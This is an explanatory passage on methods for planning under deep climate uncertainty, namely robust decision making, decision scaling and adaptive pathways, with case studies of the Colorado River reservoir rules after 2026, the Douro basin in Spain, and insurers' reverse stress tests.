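In **robust decision making**, planners compare plans across many possible futures without first deciding how likely each one is. They set a goal, here that the reservoir never runs dry, and simulate every plan in every future. They then look for what the failures have in common, design a better plan and test again. The last column assumes 80 futures, with average inflow in the worst three-year drought evenly spaced from 6 to 10 million.

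The method needs a model that runs quickly and remains credible outside the historical record. A neural network that cannot predict runoff above some ceiling could make every levee look safe in the wettest futures. The results also depend on which futures the planners include. If they left out the 20 driest, raising the dam would succeed in all 60 that remained, and cutting demand as well would appear to add nothing. The share of futures in which a plan succeeds is therefore a poor guide to its probability of success.

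PIK's *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*, from a climate research institute in Potsdam, describe a water agency that tested its plans in this way. In the simulations, investing more in efficiency and stormwater capture whenever shortages were projected removed over 80% of the high-cost outcomes that the analysis had first identified. This shows that the method can improve a plan by the analysis's own measures, but not that the agency later avoided those costs. RAND, the American research organisation where the method originated, advises water managers to decide first whether their problem warrants it. *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* (Groves, Bloom and colleagues, 2013) demonstrates a simpler version for agencies in California's Sierra foothills, where El Dorado Irrigation District operates.

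In **decision scaling**, planners first reduce the inflow step by step until each plan fails, which gives the first two columns of figures in the table. They then use climate projections to judge how plausible such declines are. Suppose that drought inflow falls by more than 5% in 12 of 20 climate projections, by more than 17% in four and by more than 23% in one. Raising the dam would then be enough in 16 of the 20. When new projections appear, the planners need to repeat only the comparison with projections.

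This method requires a model that responds correctly as conditions get worse. Planners must choose which conditions to vary, and if they vary only the inflow, they will miss the extra water people use in hotter summers. They must also decide how much weight to give the count of projections, since climate models that share code and data are not independent. UNESCO publishes a guide to a related method, which also starts with the planners' objectives and the risks they are willing to accept.

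**Adaptive pathways** spread the decision over time. Planners map out a sequence of actions. Taituarā's *Infrastructure planning in a dynamic environment* explains that they also choose signals and triggers that indicate when they need to make the next decision. The town might cut demand now and raise the dam later if droughts get worse.

The trigger must allow for construction time. Suppose the inflow in a severe drought starts at 8.4 million and declines by 0.05 million a year, and that raising the dam takes eight years. With lower demand, the reservoir fails when the inflow drops below 7.5 million, so work must start when it reaches 7.5 + 8 × 0.05 = 7.9 million. This happens in year 10, and the higher dam is ready in year 18, when the inflow reaches 7.5 million. If the inflow declines twice as fast, the town reaches the trigger in year 5 and finishes the dam in year 13, but the inflow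 reaches 7.5 million in year 9, so the town has four years without enough protection.

A pathway therefore still depends on a forecast of how fast conditions will change. Severe droughts are also too rare for anyone to observe this inflow every year, so the town must estimate it with a model or watch something else, such as the ten-year average inflow. A run of dry years could then trigger the work too soon. Planners can test a trigger against several rates of change before adopting it. Deep South Challenge's *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate* (2021) covers how to use scenarios for this in New Zealand.

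New Zealand also has some of the longest experience with the method. *Dynamic adaptive pathways planning for adaptation* (Lawrence, Gallop and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of practice there and lists uses in coastal management, flood protection, infrastructure and conservation. It also describes a gap between knowing the likely effects of climate change and acting on them in advance. The review is good evidence that planners can use the method, but ten years is too short to judge whether the triggers were right, because most of the works the method is meant to guide will last for decades.

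### The Colorado River after 2026

The US Bureau of Reclamation has used methods of this kind to compare new rules for Lake Powell and Lake Mead. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) explains why the agency did not rely on the usual risk percentages. These percentages depend heavily on the river flows that modelers assume, and scientists don't agree on how likely different flows are.

Reclamation combined 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels and simulated each set of rules in all 1,200 futures, from 2027 to 2060. It ranked the sets of rules by the share of futures in which they met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. An algorithm then searched for the kind of drought that best separated the futures in which the rules met the goal from those in which they failed.

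Under the Supply Driven proposal, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river's natural flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. From 2012 to 2021 it averaged 11.8 million. As in decision scaling, anyone can compare the point of failure with the historical record without deciding which climate projection is right. The boundary is approximate, because Reclamation set it so that about 90% of the futures on the safe side succeeded. That does not mean that 90% of those on the other side failed.

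Staff used their judgment mainly in choosing the flows. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), they took 200 sequences from three existing sets and used an algorithm to add 200 more with patterns that these lacked. Before the last part of the selection, they removed 996 very wet sequences because they considered the high flows dubious. They may well be right, but removing these sequences also lowers the share of futures in which a plan avoids drought problems.

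Reclamation opened the method to people outside the agency through a website where they could design and test their own rules. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and created 356 strategies, and the tool had helped shape two of the official proposals. In a coalition's comments on the draft, Audubon (2026) welcomed the move away from assuming that the river would soon recover.

The analysis did not bring the seven states to an agreement. After four years of talks, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) proposed a ten-year framework, with detailed rules normally lasting two years at a time. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced the first two-year rules on 21 August, shortly after both reservoirs had reached record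 lows. Nevada sued three days later, and Arizona has since joined the case, according to Duhownik's *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*. Both states object partly because the plan imposes no mandatory cuts upstream. No set of scenarios could resolve that dispute, because it is about fairness and law.

Short-term rules let planners respond to new evidence, but they make it harder to invest. In *Federal Colorado River plan leaves states guessing every two years*, Bill Hasencamp of the Metropolitan Water District, which supplies much of Southern California, complained to Becker that his agency could deal with one cut but not with the prospect of another every two years. New supply projects often take decades to build, so a pathway suits them better if it also specifies what will happen after each trigger.

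Under the new framework, a forecast that Lake Powell will fall below 3,500 feet, or Lake Mead below 1,000, triggers consultation on further action but does not commit anyone to a particular cut. Planners also cannot count on an action just because they have defined its trigger. KUNC's *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump administration privileges hydropower over ecosystems* (2026) reports that conditions at the dam, which forms Lake Powell, had met scientific thresholds for releasing water to help a threatened fish and rebuild eroded beaches. Reclamation decided against the releases for the fish, citing the loss of hydropower, and experts thought a release for the beaches highly unlikely. This was a deliberate override, in which the agency weighed one purpose of the dam against another.

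### The Douro basin

*Actionable human–water system modelling under uncertainty* (Gil-García, Montilla-López and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar approach to the Spanish part of the Douro basin, where irrigation takes 89% of the water used. The paper cites a review of 198 studies of how people and water systems interact. Only seven of those studies examined uncertainty about the structure of the models, and none covered all three main kinds of uncertainty (inputs, parameters and structure).

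The team linked four kinds of model in a chain:

1. Four climate models simulated three levels of greenhouse gas emissions.
2. Eight hydrological models turned the results into river flows. Not every pairing was available, which left 86 combinations instead of 96.
3. AQUATOOL, the decision support system that the basin authority's consultant uses, divided the water among farming districts under three management plans. This produced 258 futures.
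4. Five economic models estimated how farmers would respond and what they would lose.

Small differences in water allocation sometimes caused large differences in losses. In one group of districts, cutting the allocation by up to 5% reduced profits by less than 0.5%, but a 10% cut reduced them by 12%. Farmers first stop irrigating wheat, which earns them little, and once that saving runs out they have to give up valuable crops such as vegetables and sugar beet. A planner who saw only the median allocation could badly underestimate the cost of a slightly drier future. The plan that expanded irrigation caused the largest losses, because it gave water to upstream users and left less for those downstream.

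All five economic models matched farmers' choices in the reference year exactly, but their predictions of how farmers would respond to less water often differed considerably. The perfect fit therefore gave no reason to prefer one model over another. Data on crop choices went back only to 2004, too short a record to test the forecasts well.

The researchers also left one hydrological model out of their maps of best estimates. It predicted far less water than the others, and under its predictions nearly all profit and employment disappeared in most years. The model was probably wrong, but its disagreement with the others does not prove that. Removing a model only because its results are unwelcome makes an ensemble less useful, so researchers need a reason they could have given before seeing the results.

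The basin authority has commissioned assessments of four proposed reservoirs using versions of this system, though only one assessment used the version with several competing models. The commissions are evidence that officials find the work usable, but they don't establish that it led to better decisions.

### Checks that do not need the main model

An insurer can add up everything it covers in one area without knowing how likely a disaster is. Suppose it insures 2,000 houses in a wooded valley for $400,000 each, or $800 million in total, and has $500 million in capital. In its catastrophe model, the yearly chance of a fire destroying the whole valley is 0.01%, which adds only $80,000 to the average annual loss. But the total shows that the insurer could not survive such a fire, whether or not that probability is right. The Systemic Risk of Modelling Working Party recommends such checks because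 they can reveal when an insurer relies too much on a low modelled probability.

A reverse stress test starts with ruin and works back to the mildest event that could cause it. For this insurer, that is a fire that destroys 63% of the insured value in the valley. The invented reservoir would run dry after one year with an inflow below 4 million cubic metres, two years averaging below 7 million, or five years averaging below 8.8 million. The five-year drought is easy to overlook because every year in it could be wetter than the average year of the worst three-year drought on record. The reservoir calculation uses only the reservoir's size and the town's demand, so an error in the runoff model cannot affect it.

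These checks help staff identify the few events for which the model's probability matters most, so that they can look for other evidence about those events. The checks cannot determine how much protection to buy. An insurer that held enough capital to survive the loss of every house it covers would have to charge more than most customers could pay.

The working party also suggests that insurers train for model failure, as pilots practise landing by hand. An insurer could ask underwriters to price a set of policies without the usual software, and a water agency could turn off its runoff model for a day in February and ask staff to forecast from the snow, soil and weather. The working party reports no trial of such exercises, but they should at least show whether anyone can still do the work without the models.

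Near misses also provide evidence if people treat them as warnings. The town's reservoir had 1.2 million cubic metres left after the worst drought, and one more year like those three would have emptied it. The town's managers could instead take the remaining water as proof that the reservoir is large enough.

### Objections to planning with many futures

Even a large set of futures can leave out a possibility or share an error. Researchers working with Reclamation found that none of its existing sets of river flows combined a long-term drying trend with year-to-year swings at least as large as today's. They built a new set that did, but could do so only because someone had thought to look for that combination. In the Douro study, AQUATOOL allocated the water in all 258 futures, so a mistake in its allocation rules would have affected every future. Adding models, as in the simulated insurance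 market, helps only if the models make different mistakes.

Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports complaints from experts that some of the cuts in Reclamation's draft were too small and that the flow estimates did not allow for future scarcity caused by climate change. The complaint about the flow estimates is hard to reconcile with the published flows, because at least half the sequences contain a drought of two to 20 years that is worse than any since 1906. The complaint about the cuts is stronger, because they may still be too small for the severe droughts the plan was tested against.

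Critics can also argue that so many scenarios delay decisions. The draft ran to 1,600 pages with 33 appendices, and the states have already negotiated for longer than they did over the 2007 rules, which took three years or less. But they had much less water to share this time, and the upstream states refused mandatory cuts, so the delay is weak evidence against the method. Gil-García and colleagues accept that a model with many uncertain parts can produce results too varied to use, but they reply that a few inputs usually cause most of the variation, so planners can concentrate on those.

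The objection closest to automation bias is that planners may trust the new method as uncritically as the old one. Someone who reads that a plan succeeded in 75% of futures could easily think it has a 75% chance of success. Reclamation says its scores are for ranking plans, but it also chose one set of flows, based on continued drying, as a reference to help readers judge how likely bad outcomes are. Readers may anchor on that set as they once did on the historical average. Treating all futures equally does not avoid the problem because, as Gil-García and colleagues note, equal treatment also gives each future a weight.

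Neither team tested whether people who used its results became better at noticing a wrong assumption. An experiment could give planners a set of futures with a known gap and measure how many find it. Until then, agencies can at least publish the driest and wettest conditions they tested beside each score, and check every year whether the river is still within that range.
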